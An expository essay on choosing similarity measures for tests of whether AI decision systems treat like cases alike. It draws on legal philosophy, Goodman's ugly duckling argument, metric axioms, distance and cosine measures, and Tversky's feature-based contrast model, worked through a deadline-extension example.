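# Choosing a similarity measure for tests of whether AI systems treat like cases alike

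## What "treat like cases alike" asks of a test

A consistency test checks whether a decision-maker gives similar answers to similar cases. People run such tests on AI systems that rank job applicants, score loans or advise officials. They give the system two cases, compare its answers, and count a large gap as a fault if the cases were alike. To judge whether they were alike, the test needs a similarity measure, a rule that gives every pair of cases a number for how alike they are. There are two main accounts of what the number should reflect. One treats cases as points in a space, where closer points are more alike. The other treats each case as a set of features, and likeness depends on which features two cases share and which only one of them has. The two accounts can rank the same pairs differently, so the choice between them can decide whether a system passes.

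Suppose that an office uses an AI assistant to recommend whether to extend a filing deadline, and that three late applicants write in.

- Request 1 cites a hospital stay.
- Request 2 cites a hospital stay and adds that this is the applicant's first late filing.
- Request 3 cites only a first late filing.

Both facts count in the applicant's favor. Requests 1 and 2 share the illness, requests 2 and 3 share the clean record, and requests 1 and 3 have no ground in common but are alike in offering only one each. We have to decide which of these similarities counts before we can call the assistant inconsistent.

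### An empty form

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, half-seriously blames Aristotle for the maxim, which appears in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Most later writers argue about the version that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart's version has two parts: treat like cases alike, and treat different cases differently. A court would break the first by punishing red-haired murderers more harshly than other murderers, and the second by treating sane and insane killers the same.

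It is easy to build a test that checks only whether a system treats like cases alike, and not whether it treats different cases differently. An assistant that refused every request for an extension would get a perfect score on such a test, because it would treat all like requests alike.

Hart objected that his own formula offers no guidance by itself. Any group of people will resemble each other in some respects and differ in others (a respect is a property used to compare cases, such as income or the reason for a request). Until someone says which respects are relevant, the formula "must remain an empty form." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "equal" as an incomplete predicate, so anyone who uses it must answer the question "equal in what respect?" Hart compared justice with tallness. A tall child may be no taller than a short man, because the standard for "tall" depends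 on the kind of thing one is measuring. He thought justice was harder because people also dispute the standard for a single kind of case.

People do not always dispute which similarities matter. When the complaint is that an official applied a law unevenly, the law itself specifies them. A judge applies the law against murder fairly by applying it to all those, and only those, who did what it forbids. When the complaint is about the law itself, people rely on its purpose or on their wider moral outlook. Purpose sometimes settles the matter. For example, a poverty relief scheme has to take need into account, whatever else its critics disagree about.

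The same division applies to the deadline assistant. If the office has a written policy that lists hospital stays and first late filings as grounds, a tester who wants to know whether the assistant follows the policy evenly can take the respects straight from it. If the worry is that the policy is unfair, say because it recognizes an applicant's own illness and ignores a sick child's, then a measure built on the policy will never show the problem. (Who should pick the respects when no policy supplies them is a question in its own right.)

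### Westen's objection and the replies to it

The law professor Peter Westen drew a harsher conclusion in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He held that the principle is incomplete, and that once someone completes it, it adds nothing. Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, a reply from the same year, laid out the steps of the argument.

"Alike" must mean alike in the respects that matter morally. If it meant alike in every respect, the maxim would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in at least one respect, everyone would have to get the same treatment. But saying which respects matter means adopting a rule about who should get what, and anyone who has the rule can apply it to each person separately. Under the rule "extend the deadline for anyone who was in the hospital," requests 1 and 2 each qualify because the person asking was in the hospital, and comparing the two requests adds nothing.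 Westen also thought that the language of equality causes confusion and logical errors, and he wanted lawyers to stop using it.

*The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991), a review of Westen's later book on the subject, gives the example of a city police department with a minimum height that few women meet. Critics call the rule unequal because it shuts out women. The department can answer that it applies one standard to everybody and rejects short men too. Both sides can claim the word "equal," so the word doesn't settle which of them is right. They disagree about whether height is a proper qualification for police work.

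Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious, that equality is insufficient by itself, and that the principle is still needed to show that a difference in treatment matters at all. That seems right, though it gives a tester little guidance. Burton challenged the other half of Westen's argument, the idea that rules can stand on their own. The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech," but those words do not settle whether it protects hanging the Governor in effigy. A court has to ask whether the act is more like a public speech against the Governor or more like some act that nobody thinks is protected. Applying a rule therefore involves judgments of likeness, and if those are empty, then rules are empty too. Waldron himself replied that people arguing over which rule to adopt often appeal to the equal worth of those it will govern,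 so equality still matters in choosing the rules.

For testing, the most useful reply starts from Andrei Marmor's suggestion, in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* (2005), that the interesting cases for the maxim are judicial decisions that reasons do not entirely determine. Suppose the office's policy allows extensions for "good cause," and sensible officials differ over whether a first late filing is enough. Then an official could defensibly grant or refuse request 3. Granting an extension to one applicant and refusing it to another with the same record and the same excuse is much harder to defend. The rule about good cause cannot explain why, because it permits each decision on its own, and the fault appears only when the two are compared. Peters, in *Equality Revisited*, agreed with Westen that the traditional wording is a tautology, but identified a version that is not: the fact that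 one person received a certain treatment is itself a reason bearing on how to treat another.

This also makes a consistency test useful, because it needs no answer key. A tester who doesn't know whether a first late filing should earn an extension can still check whether the assistant decides similar cases the same way. In *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey of fairness definitions, Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) distinguish comparative justice, which depends on what others receive, from non-comparative justice, which depends only on a person's own relevant qualities. A consistency test measures only comparative justice.

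The drawback is that equal treatment can still be unjust. Waldron repeats an example that Westen took from the philosopher William Frankena, in which a ruler boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself. The ruler acts unjustly, but he treats everyone the same. Hart likewise accepted that officials can administer an unjust law justly. A deadline assistant that refuses everyone who was in the hospital would pass a consistency test while getting all of those cases wrong. And when two like requests do get different answers, the test doesn't show which answer to correct.

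Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, have since formalized the maxim and drawn out its implications. They could derive both Aristotle's principle of proportionality and Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity in law directly from it, so it is not vacuous. But it also settles far more cases than they think anyone would want, and in ways most philosophers and legal theorists would reject. So Westen seems to have been wrong that the maxim does nothing, but he was right that someone must first decide which features to compare. Even in the example of the two applicants with "the same record and the same excuse," somebody had already decided to compare records and excuses.

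### Why counting every respect does not help

A tester cannot avoid that decision by comparing the requests on every property they have and using the totals to judge which are most alike. This sounds more neutral than choosing certain properties, but it fails completely for a simple arithmetic reason.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), counted properties by treating each one as the class of things that have it. Three requests give eight possible classes (2 × 2 × 2), because each request is either in a class or out of it. None of the eight is far-fetched, since each can be defined by joining the two facts in the requests with "and," "or" and "not."

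| Requests in the class | A property that picks them out |
|---|---|
| none | cites neither fact |
| 1 | cites a hospital stay only |
| 2 | cites both facts |
| 3 | cites a first late filing only |
| 1 and 2 | cites a hospital stay |
| 2 and 3 | cites a first late filing |
| 1 and 3 | cites exactly one of the facts |
| 1, 2 and 3 | cites at least one of the facts |

Requests 1 and 2 appear together in two classes, "cites a hospital stay" and "cites at least one of the facts." Requests 2 and 3 also appear together in two, and so do requests 1 and 3. By the number of classes they share, all three pairs are equally alike.

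Adding more cases does not break the tie. A collection of *n* things has 2ⁿ classes. A class that contains both members of a given pair may include or omit each of the other *n* − 2 things, so any pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes. (Goodman gave the total as 2ⁿ − 1 because he left out the empty class, which doesn't affect these counts because it contains neither member of any pair.) Another 2ⁿ⁻² classes contain only the first member of the pair, and 2ⁿ⁻² more contain only the second. If we measure likeness as the number of properties the pair shares divided by the number that at least one member has, every pair in every finite collection scores one third.

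The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a more general version in the 1960s, using predicates (descriptions such as "is white") in place of classes. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, after the Hans Christian Andersen story, because on this way of counting a duckling resembles a swan as much as one swan resembles another. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson considers possible ways to avoid this result. The tie already appears with three things and eight classes, so it doesn't depend on things having infinitely many properties, as many writers suppose. Others would count only genuine properties and exclude artificial ones like "cites exactly one of the facts," but Blumson argues that several well-motivated lists of genuine properties lead to the same problem. The philosopher David Armstrong, for instance, accepted properties built with "and"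 but rejected those built with "or" or "not." On Blumson's analysis, this leaves each thing with at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other at all. Blumson defends keeping the properties and weighting them by how natural or important they are.

Weights do break the tie. If "cites a hospital stay" and "cites a first late filing" each get a weight of 1 and the other six get 0, requests 1 and 2 share a weight of 1, requests 2 and 3 share a weight of 1, and requests 1 and 3 share nothing. If all the weight goes to "cites exactly one of the facts" instead, only requests 1 and 3 are alike. That second weighting is unreasonable for a deadline office. But automatic measures have weights too, which their users may not know, and a program that scored texts mainly by length might come close to the second weighting without anyone intending it.

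Goodman considered weighting respects by importance but distrusted the idea, because importance changes with context and with the interests of whoever is comparing. He imagined three glasses, two with colorless liquid and one with bright red. The colorless two look most alike, but the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with a vegetable dye. To a thirsty person, the first and third are more alike. This is a problem for a philosopher who wants a fixed relation of similarity, but less so for a tester, because the purpose of a test can fix the weights, much as thirst does with the glasses. Goodman also made a complaint much like Westen's: to say that two things are similar in having a certain property is only to say that they both have it, so the word "similar" is superfluous once the respect is named. He is right when there is only one yes-or-no respect, and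 a tester could then simply sort the requests into two piles. But when there are several respects of unequal weight, or respects that come in degrees, such as the number of days late, the tester needs a similarity measure, which is a rule for combining them.

The tester has to fix the respects and their weights before looking at the answers, so that a defender cannot choose them afterwards to fit the results. Kvernenes's *A Teleological Challenge for Relevant Similarity* applies the ugly duckling theorem to legal cases and considers a common safeguard, which counts a similarity only if it holds between all the cases that belong together and none of the others. The safeguard fails because every case has some feature or combination of features that no other case has, so anyone can unite any group of cases by joining those features with "or." Suppose the assistant extends the deadline for requests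 1 and 3 and refuses request 2, which has the strongest grounds of the three. A defender who may choose the respects afterwards can reply that the assistant treated like cases alike, because it favored requests that cite exactly one fact.

### The parts of a test

The standard statement of the principle in computer science comes from a 2012 paper on fair classification by Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues. It says that any two individuals who are similar with respect to a particular task should receive similar classifications (quoted in Cerbone 2021, *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*). To make this exact, Dwork and her colleagues assume a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1 for every two individuals *x* and *y*. Their classifier may use chance, so it assigns each individual *x* a set of probabilities *M*(*x*) over the possible outcomes. The distance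 between *M*(*x*) and *M*(*y*) may be no larger than *d*(*x*, *y*), which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition.

Every consistency test, including ones whose designers never wrote down a formula, needs the same four parts.

1. The pairs of cases to compare.
2. The input measure, which gives the likeness of the two cases in a pair.
3. The output measure, which gives the likeness of their treatment.
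4. The allowed difference, which says how far apart the treatments may be, given how alike the cases are.

Choosing which pairs to compare can involve a judgment about which cases are alike. Three requests make three pairs, but a thousand make 499,500, so a tester with many cases will usually check only some of the pairs. A common design uses counterfactual pairs, two inputs that are identical except for one attribute, such as the applicant's name. A tester who counts any difference between the two outputs as a fault has already chosen an input measure, at least in part, because they are treating inputs that differ only in name as fully alike.

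The emptiness objection applies to the input measure. Cerbone asks what "similar" means in Dwork's rule, and worries that the reasoning is circular because the measure depends on already having sorted good similarities from bad ones. One of his examples is a delivery robot that has learned from records to avoid neighborhoods with a history of heavy policing. If a designer counts customers as similar when they live in the same area, the bias remains, because the robot can avoid a whole neighborhood while treating all its residents the same.

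For the deadline assistant, the output measure could simply be whether two recommendations match. If the assistant's answers vary from run to run, a tester can submit each request many times, record how often the assistant recommends an extension, and compare the two rates. Written replies are harder to compare because two refusals can differ in tone or in the advice they offer, and a measure based only on the verdict will miss those differences.

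The tester also chooses how much difference to allow. Waldron points out that whether two things count as equal depends on the scale and its margin of error. Two objects that weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces on a laboratory balance both weigh a pound on a grocer's scale, and the right scale depends on why one is weighing them. He applies this to voting, where someone can call adult citizens equally rational even though intelligence tests would show large differences in their reasoning ability. A crude measure that registers only whether a person can reason is good enough for deciding who gets a vote. Similarly, a tester who lets the assistant's extension rates for two like requests differ by five percentage points has made a judgment about what matters in that office.

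Dwork's rule sets only a maximum difference in treatment. It therefore covers the first half of Hart's principle, treating like cases alike, but not the second, treating different cases differently. An assistant that refuses everybody satisfies the rule under any input measure. A tester who also wants different cases to get different answers has to add a minimum difference in treatment for pairs that are far enough apart.

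### What makes a measure a metric

The word "distance" in Dwork's rule brings assumptions with it. In mathematics a distance in the full sense, a metric, has to obey three axioms. For any cases *a*, *b* and *c*:

- *d*(*a*, *b*) is never negative, and it is zero only when *a* and *b* are the same thing.
- *d*(*a*, *b*) = *d*(*b*, *a*). This is symmetry: *a* is exactly as far from *b* as *b* is from *a*.
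- *d*(*a*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*). This is the triangle inequality: going from *a* to *c* by way of *b* is never shorter than going directly.

Straight-line distances on a map satisfy all three. Driving distances in a town with one-way streets may not be symmetric, because the way back can be longer than the way there.

Each axiom, when applied to requests for an extension, becomes a claim about likeness that someone could reject. If two requests differ only in the applicant's name, a tester who thinks names are irrelevant wants the distance between them to be zero, but the first axiom allows zero distance only between a thing and itself. Testers usually fix this by leaving the name out of the description, so that the two requests count as one case. Symmetry means that request 1 is as far from request 2 as request 2 is from request 1, even though request 2 contains everything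 in request 1 and a further point in the applicant's favor. Requests 1 and 3 have no ground in common, but each shares one with request 2. Under the triangle inequality, a tester who places both of them close to request 2 must also place them fairly close to each other.

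## Measuring likeness as distance

The geometric account of similarity treats cases as points in a space. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, called geometric models probably the most widely used models for similarity data. Most automatic measures of text similarity are also geometric.

We can place the three requests in a space by giving each one two coordinates. The first is 1 if the applicant cites a hospital stay and 0 if not. The second is 1 if the applicant cites a first late filing and 0 if not. Request 1 is then (1, 0), request 2 is (1, 1) and request 3 is (0, 1). These points are three corners of a square, with request 2 at the corner between the other two.

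### Three distance formulas

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points *x* and *y*:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)²)

City-block distance adds up the differences, like a walk along streets that meet at right angles:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂|

Each further respect in which cases are compared adds a term of the same kind, and a tester who thinks illness matters more can multiply the illness term by a weight.

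Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how the coordinates vary in some body of data:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √((*x* − *y*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *y*))

Here *S* is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how much the coordinates vary together. Suppose 40 of the office's last 100 requests cited only a hospital stay, 40 cited only a first late filing, 10 cited both and 10 cited neither. Each coordinate then has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.15.

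| Distance | Requests 1 and 2 | Requests 2 and 3 | Requests 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| City-block | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.24 |

All three are metrics, but the Mahalanobis distance reverses the ranking and makes requests 1 and 3 the closest pair. Past applicants mostly differed by having one ground in place of the other, so that swap counts as a small difference, while adding a second ground goes against the pattern and counts as a larger one. This makes sense for spotting unusual requests. It is harder to defend in a fairness test, because how alike two applicants are would depend on what other people happened to write. (A tester can also fit the matrix to people's judgments of likeness instead of taking it from past requests.)

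### Recovering the points from ratings

We chose those coordinates ourselves. Multidimensional scaling instead starts from ratings of how alike things are and finds points whose distances fit those ratings.

Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, applied it to photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They took existing ratings, in which people had scored the similarity of every pair from 0 to 10, rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted each from 1 to get a dissimilarity. For each set, a program then placed 120 points, one per photograph, and moved them until the pairs that people had rated less alike lay further apart. In its final stage the program had to match only the order of the ratings, not their exact sizes. Adding dimensions improves the fit, so the researchers used four, the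 smallest number that brought "stress," a measure of how badly the points fit the ratings, below 0.2 for every set.

The resulting map can differ from the physical measurements. The psychologist Roger Shepard, who developed much of the method, applied it to ratings of 14 pure colors. Wavelengths run along a line, but the points formed a circle, because people see red and violet, at opposite ends of the line, as more alike than either is to green (Shepard, 1994, *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*). The same could happen with the number of days late. One and three days are numerically as far apart as 41 and 43 days, but experienced officials may well not see the two pairs as equally similar.

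### How quickly likeness falls

Shepard also proposed a law for turning distance into similarity:

*s* = *e*^(−*d*)

Similarity is 1 at a distance of zero. As distance grows, it drops steeply at first and then levels off. Shepard's version divides *d* by a constant, which only sets the unit of distance. With Euclidean distance, similarity is 0.37 for requests 1 and 2 and for requests 2 and 3, and 0.24 for requests 1 and 3. City-block distance lowers the similarity of requests 1 and 3 to 0.14.

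*Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, by Shepard and Kannappan, summarizes the argument behind the law, which is about when to extend a conclusion from one thing to another. Suppose someone learns that an unfamiliar berry is poisonous. The poisonous kind must occupy some region of the space that includes this berry, but the person doesn't know where the region's edges are. A second berry is dangerous if the same region covers it, and a region that covers the first berry is more likely to cover a near neighbor than a distant one. Averaging over all possible regions gives a curve that is close to exponential under any reasonable assumption about their sizes, and exactly exponential if the person assumes as little as possible. Shepard adds that a similar curve holds for things described by yes-or-no features, with distance measured as the weighted number of features in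 which they differ. For our three requests, this weighted number is the city-block distance.

Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on their photographs. An exponential curve explained 85 percent of the variation in similarity ratings for animals, 58 percent for fruits and 65 percent for vegetables. A straight line explained less, at 78, 44 and 51 percent. But a quadratic curve fit almost as well as the exponential, so the data support a steep early drop more firmly than this exact formula. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) tried several curves on people's descriptions of abstract shapes and reported a weaker exponential fit, probably because the shapes were ambiguous.

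In other experiments, on how people identify and sort objects, Nosofsky found a Gaussian relation, in which similarity depends on the square of the distance. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, suggest that the Gaussian appears when people have trouble telling the items apart, and that Shepard's exponential law holds when they don't. An official can easily tell a hospital stay from a clean record, so on that view the exponential is the better default here. The choice has no effect on a test that only checks whether two requests are closer than some cutoff. It matters when the similarity itself enters the calculation, because small differences reduce similarity much less under a Gaussian. At a distance of 0.1, the similarity is 0.99 under the Gaussian and 0.90 under the exponential.

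Marjieh and colleagues also asked how likely one photographed animal was to have a certain enzyme if the other had it. The answers correlated with the similarity ratings at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables, so the wording of the question can change the measure a good deal. For a consistency test, I expect "would a reason to extend this deadline also be a reason to extend that one?" to be more useful than "how similar are these requests?"

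### When differences add up

Whether Euclidean or city-block distance describes people better depends on how they perceive the dimensions being compared. Psychologists call two dimensions integral if people take them in as a whole, like the lightness and saturation of a single patch of color. They call them separable if people can easily attend to one at a time, like the size of a circle and the tilt of a line drawn inside it. Euclidean distance tends to fit integral dimensions, and city-block distance tends to fit separable ones. City-block distance adds up the differences on each dimension, which people can do only if they notice those differences separately.

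Shepard derives the same pattern from the argument about regions. If regions that are long in one dimension tend to be long in the other too, the points equally similar to a given point form roughly a circle or an ellipse around it, as they do under Euclidean distance. If the two lengths are unrelated, those points form a diamond, as they do under city-block distance.

Hyman and Well (1968), in *Perceptual separability and spatial models*, tested whether making dimensions easier to separate would change which distance measure fits people's similarity judgments. Eight people judged sets of eight cards by sliding each card closer to a standard card the more similar it looked. In one set, each card had a single red patch that varied in lightness and saturation. In another, each card had two patches, one varying only in lightness and the other only in saturation. On an index where 0 is perfectly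 Euclidean and 4 is perfectly city-block, judgments of the single patches scored 0.9, not significantly different from Euclidean, and judgments of the split patches scored 4.0. The other six sets, four of them made of circles with a line inside, scored between 3.6 and 4.0.

The first experiment was flawed because some participants realized that the geometric cards used only four values on each dimension, and one counted the steps between cards, which produces city-block distances however the cards look. Hyman and Well therefore ran a second experiment with new participants and fewer sessions. For the twelve people who never saw more than three cards at once, the single patches scored 0.4 and the other sets between 1.6 and 2.7. The difference was in the same direction as before but smaller, and Hyman and Well suggested that people's ways of combining differences lie on a continuum.

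A hospital stay and a clean record are easy to consider separately, so city-block distance seems the better choice for the deadline office, although findings about colored cards may not apply to reasons in a letter. The choice affects how much extension rates may differ between requests. If the tester allows 20 percentage points for each unit of distance, the rates for requests 1 and 3 may differ by up to 28 points under Euclidean distance and up to 40 under city-block distance.

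### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Testers who work with text often use an embedding instead of choosing coordinates themselves. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text as a point in space. It usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, few of which have a meaning anyone could name.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows that run from the origin to the two points:

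cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + …) / (length of *x* × length of *y*)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. People often subtract it from 1 to get something that behaves like a distance.

| Measure | Requests 1 and 2 | Requests 2 and 3 | Requests 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| One minus cosine | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |
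| Angle | 45° | 45° | 90° |
| Square root of one minus cosine | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 |

One minus cosine, a common "distance", is not a metric because it breaks the triangle inequality. The distances from request 1 to request 2 and from request 2 to request 3 add up to less than 0.6, while the distance from request 1 to request 3 is 1. This happens because, for arrows of length 1, one minus cosine equals half the squared Euclidean distance, and squaring stretches long distances more than short ones. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives a simple example on a number line, where the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2.

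This can make a test contradict itself. Suppose a tester applies Dwork's rule with one minus cosine as the input measure. Extension rates for requests 1 and 3 may then differ by 100 percentage points, so an assistant that always extends request 1 and always refuses request 3 passes. If the tester adds request 2, the same assistant must fail, because no extension rate for request 2 is within 29 points of both 100 percent and zero. Adding request 2 therefore lowers the effective limit for requests 1 and 3 below 100 points.

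Two easy changes give a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The first is to use the angle itself, as *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) shows. In this example, 45 and 45 degrees add up to exactly 90. The second is to use the square root of one minus cosine, as *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) shows. Both distances rank pairs in the same order as cosine similarity does, so a tester who only wants to find the most similar pairs can use cosine similarity unchanged.

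*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) points out that even the angle is a metric only if all points in the same direction count as the same point. If the coordinates were the number of hospital stays and the number of years without a late filing, the angle between an applicant at (1, 1) and one at (5, 5) would be zero. A request that cites neither fact, at (0, 0), has no direction, so its cosine similarity to anything is undefined.

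### What cosine similarity captures

Even a correct formula can give unhelpful similarities if the points are poorly placed. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models that recommend items to users. These models multiply each of a user's coordinates by the matching coordinate of an item and add the results. If we triple one coordinate for every item and divide it by three for every user, every prediction stays the same, but the cosines between items change. One common training method gives no basis for choosing between these versions. Tripling the second coordinate of our requests would lower the cosine similarity of requests 1 and 2 from 0.71 to 0.32 and raise that of requests 2 and 3 to 0.95. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues found a scaling, allowed by that training method, that gave every pair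 of different items a similarity of zero.

Another training method they studied gives unique cosines. Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect similar problems in deep ones. One of their remedies is to train the model on cosine similarity itself, which developers of text embeddings often do.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested text embeddings more directly in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They had people rate 90 pairs of chatbot responses, separately for meaning and for form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. When the researchers used the same embedding model to match the responses sentence by sentence, the correlation was 0.61, which suggests that representing a whole response as a single point loses information. The correlation with form was only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance. Ignoring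 form may help when comparing inputs, since a badly formatted request can be as deserving as a neat one. It is a drawback when comparing outputs if the tester cares whether some applicants get a clear list of next steps and others get a dense paragraph.

A few small words can also change a decision while barely changing an embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well," and finds a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. A tester should therefore check how the measure scores "I was in the hospital" against "I was not in the hospital" before relying on it.

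Similar meaning may also not be the kind of similarity a tester needs. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) found that people on online deliberation platforms were more likely to approve of statements whose embeddings were close to those of their own statements. But the authors warn that the embeddings may mostly capture meaning, which correlates with preference in such data. In the deadline office, a letter from a patient and one from a nurse who worked late at the same hospital might have similar embeddings, though only the patient was ill.

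Some researchers would replace cosine similarity. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes a measure that gives a perfect score whenever two embeddings rank their coordinates in the same order. Across 11 embedding models, it agreed better with human ratings than cosine similarity did. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given model. A measure that agrees better with ratings on average may still not be a metric or reflect the respects that matter in a particular office.

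### Advantages and assumptions

The geometric account handles quantities that come in degrees, such as income or days late, without dividing them into categories. It is also compact. The 120 animal photographs form 7,140 pairs, but a four-dimensional map describes them all with 480 coordinates. Tools for working with distances already exist, and some of them rely on the triangle inequality for their speed. If request *a* is very close to request *b*, and *b* is far from *c*, then *a* must also be far from *c*, so a search program can skip computing that distance.

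A tester who measures likeness as distance has to accept the metric axioms for every pair of cases. As Corter explains, this means accepting that every case is as similar to itself as any other case is to itself. People's similarity judgments often violate these axioms.

The standard tools can hide such violations. To prepare their enzyme judgments for scaling, Marjieh and colleagues used a formula of Shepard's that combines the judgment from *a* to *b* with the judgment from *b* to *a*, which removed any difference between the two directions before the program drew the map. In 0.8 percent of the entries, the formula gave a similarity above 1 because people had rated an image's match with itself lower than its match with another image. The researchers attributed this to noise and set every image's match with itself to 1. Corter notes that the triangle inequality is even easier to satisfy,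 because adding a large enough constant to every dissimilarity always works. For example, adding 0.42 to each of the one-minus-cosine figures for our requests gives 0.71, 0.71 and 1.42. A tester who wants to know whether people's judgments follow the axioms has to look at the raw ratings.

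## Measuring likeness by shared and distinctive features

The psychologist Amos Tversky accepted that points in a space may suit colors and tones, but he thought faces, countries and personalities differ more in many separate qualities than in amounts along a few scales. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) proposed describing each thing by a set of features and basing likeness on which features two things share and which only one has. This approach suits the reasons in a letter well. Request 1 becomes the set {hospital stay}, request 2 becomes {hospital stay, first late filing}, and request 3 becomes {first late filing}.

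### From judgments to a formula

Tversky started from people's ordering of pairs by how alike they find them, and asked what conditions that ordering must meet for a simple formula to reproduce it. If *A* and *B* are the feature sets of two cases, then *A* ∩ *B* contains their common features, *A* − *B* contains the features only the first case has, and *B* − *A* contains those only the second has.

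His matching assumption is that the similarity of *a* to *b* depends only on these three sets. His monotonicity assumption is that similarity goes up when a pair gains common features or loses distinctive ones. If we describe block letters by their straight strokes, for example, E should be more like F than like I, because E and F have more strokes in common.

Request 1 shares a ground, the hospital stay, with request 2 and none with request 3, and requests 2 and 3 each add the same fact, a first late filing. By monotonicity, request 1 is therefore more like request 2 than like request 3, whatever weight anyone puts on the two facts. Monotonicity doesn't settle whether request 2 is more like request 1 or request 3, because that depends on whether a shared hospital stay counts for more than a shared first late filing.

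The independence assumption is easier to violate. It requires that changes to two of the three sets affect the ordering in the same way whatever the third set contains. Suppose officials think that a shared hospital stay makes two requests more alike than a shared clean record does. Now suppose that one applicant in each pair also forged a hospital certificate. The shared hospital stay may then count for almost nothing, which would reverse the order. The forgery, a distinctive feature, would have changed how much a common feature counts, which independence rules out.

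The other two assumptions are technical. One requires a rich enough supply of cases, and the other keeps steps in the three components comparable. From all five, Tversky proved that there is a measure *f* and a set of weights for which this formula, the contrast model, ranks every pair exactly as the judgments do:

*S*(*a*, *b*) = *θf*(*A* ∩ *B*) − *αf*(*A* − *B*) − *βf*(*B* − *A*)

The measure *f* gives the salience of a set of features, or how prominent they are to the person comparing. The weight *θ* sets how much common features add to similarity, and *α* and *β* set how much the distinctive features of each side subtract from it. Users of the model usually also assume that the salience of a set is the sum of the saliences of its members, though this does not follow from the five assumptions.

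The theorem gives similarity scores only on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. Their zero point and unit are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call one pair twice as similar as another. Tversky meant his assumptions to describe how people judge similarity. He contrasted them with the axioms of expected utility theory, which economists propose as rules that a rational person should follow. So an office could find that its officials' judgments fit the contrast model perfectly and still think those judgments unfair.

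### What the weights do

The contrast model is a family of measures whose members differ in their weights. If *θ* is 1 and the other two weights are 0, similarity is the total salience of the common features. If *θ* is 0 and the other two are 1, the formula counts only differences. For yes-or-no features that each have a salience of 1, the total difference is then the city-block distance, which is 1, 1 and 2 for our three pairs, as before.

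People seem to give weight to common features. Gati and Tversky (1982), in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, collected similarity judgments of forms and figures from 244 high school and undergraduate students. The students judged two items more similar when both were given the same value on a new dimension, though this leaves the city-block or Euclidean distance between the items unchanged. If requests 1 and 3 both came with a letter from an employer, their city-block distance would still be 2, but a measure that counts common features would now show some likeness between them. Whether that likeness should count depends on whether the letter matters to the decision.

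The weights *α* and *β* let similarity depend on direction. In "*a* is like *b*," *a* is the subject and *b* is the referent. Tversky expected people to focus on the subject, so its distinctive features would count more than the referent's and *α* would be larger than *β*. His experiments on the direction of comparison supported this.

Tversky thought a feature's salience depended partly on stable properties, such as intensity and familiarity, and partly on how useful the feature is for sorting the items at hand. He asked one group of 35 people whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most similar to Austria, and 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent Hungary. For another group, he replaced Poland with Norway. Sweden fell to 14 percent and Hungary rose to 60, presumably because Norway and Sweden now formed an obvious pair. A tester should therefore be careful about applying weights from ratings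 of one batch of requests to a different batch.

### Jaccard, Dice and containment

The contrast model has no upper limit, which is awkward for a test that needs a number between 0 and 1. Tversky also gave a ratio model, which his theorem does not cover. Write *m* for the salience of the common features, *p* for the salience of the features that only the first case has, and *q* for the salience of those that only the second has. Then:

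similarity = *m* / (*m* + *αp* + *βq*)

Three measures in common use are ratio models with different weights.

- Jaccard similarity has *α* = *β* = 1. It divides the common features by all the features that either case has.
- Dice similarity has *α* = *β* = ½. It divides twice the common features by the sum of the two cases' features, so differences count half as much.
- Containment has *α* = 1 and *β* = 0. It is the share of the first case's features that the second case also has.

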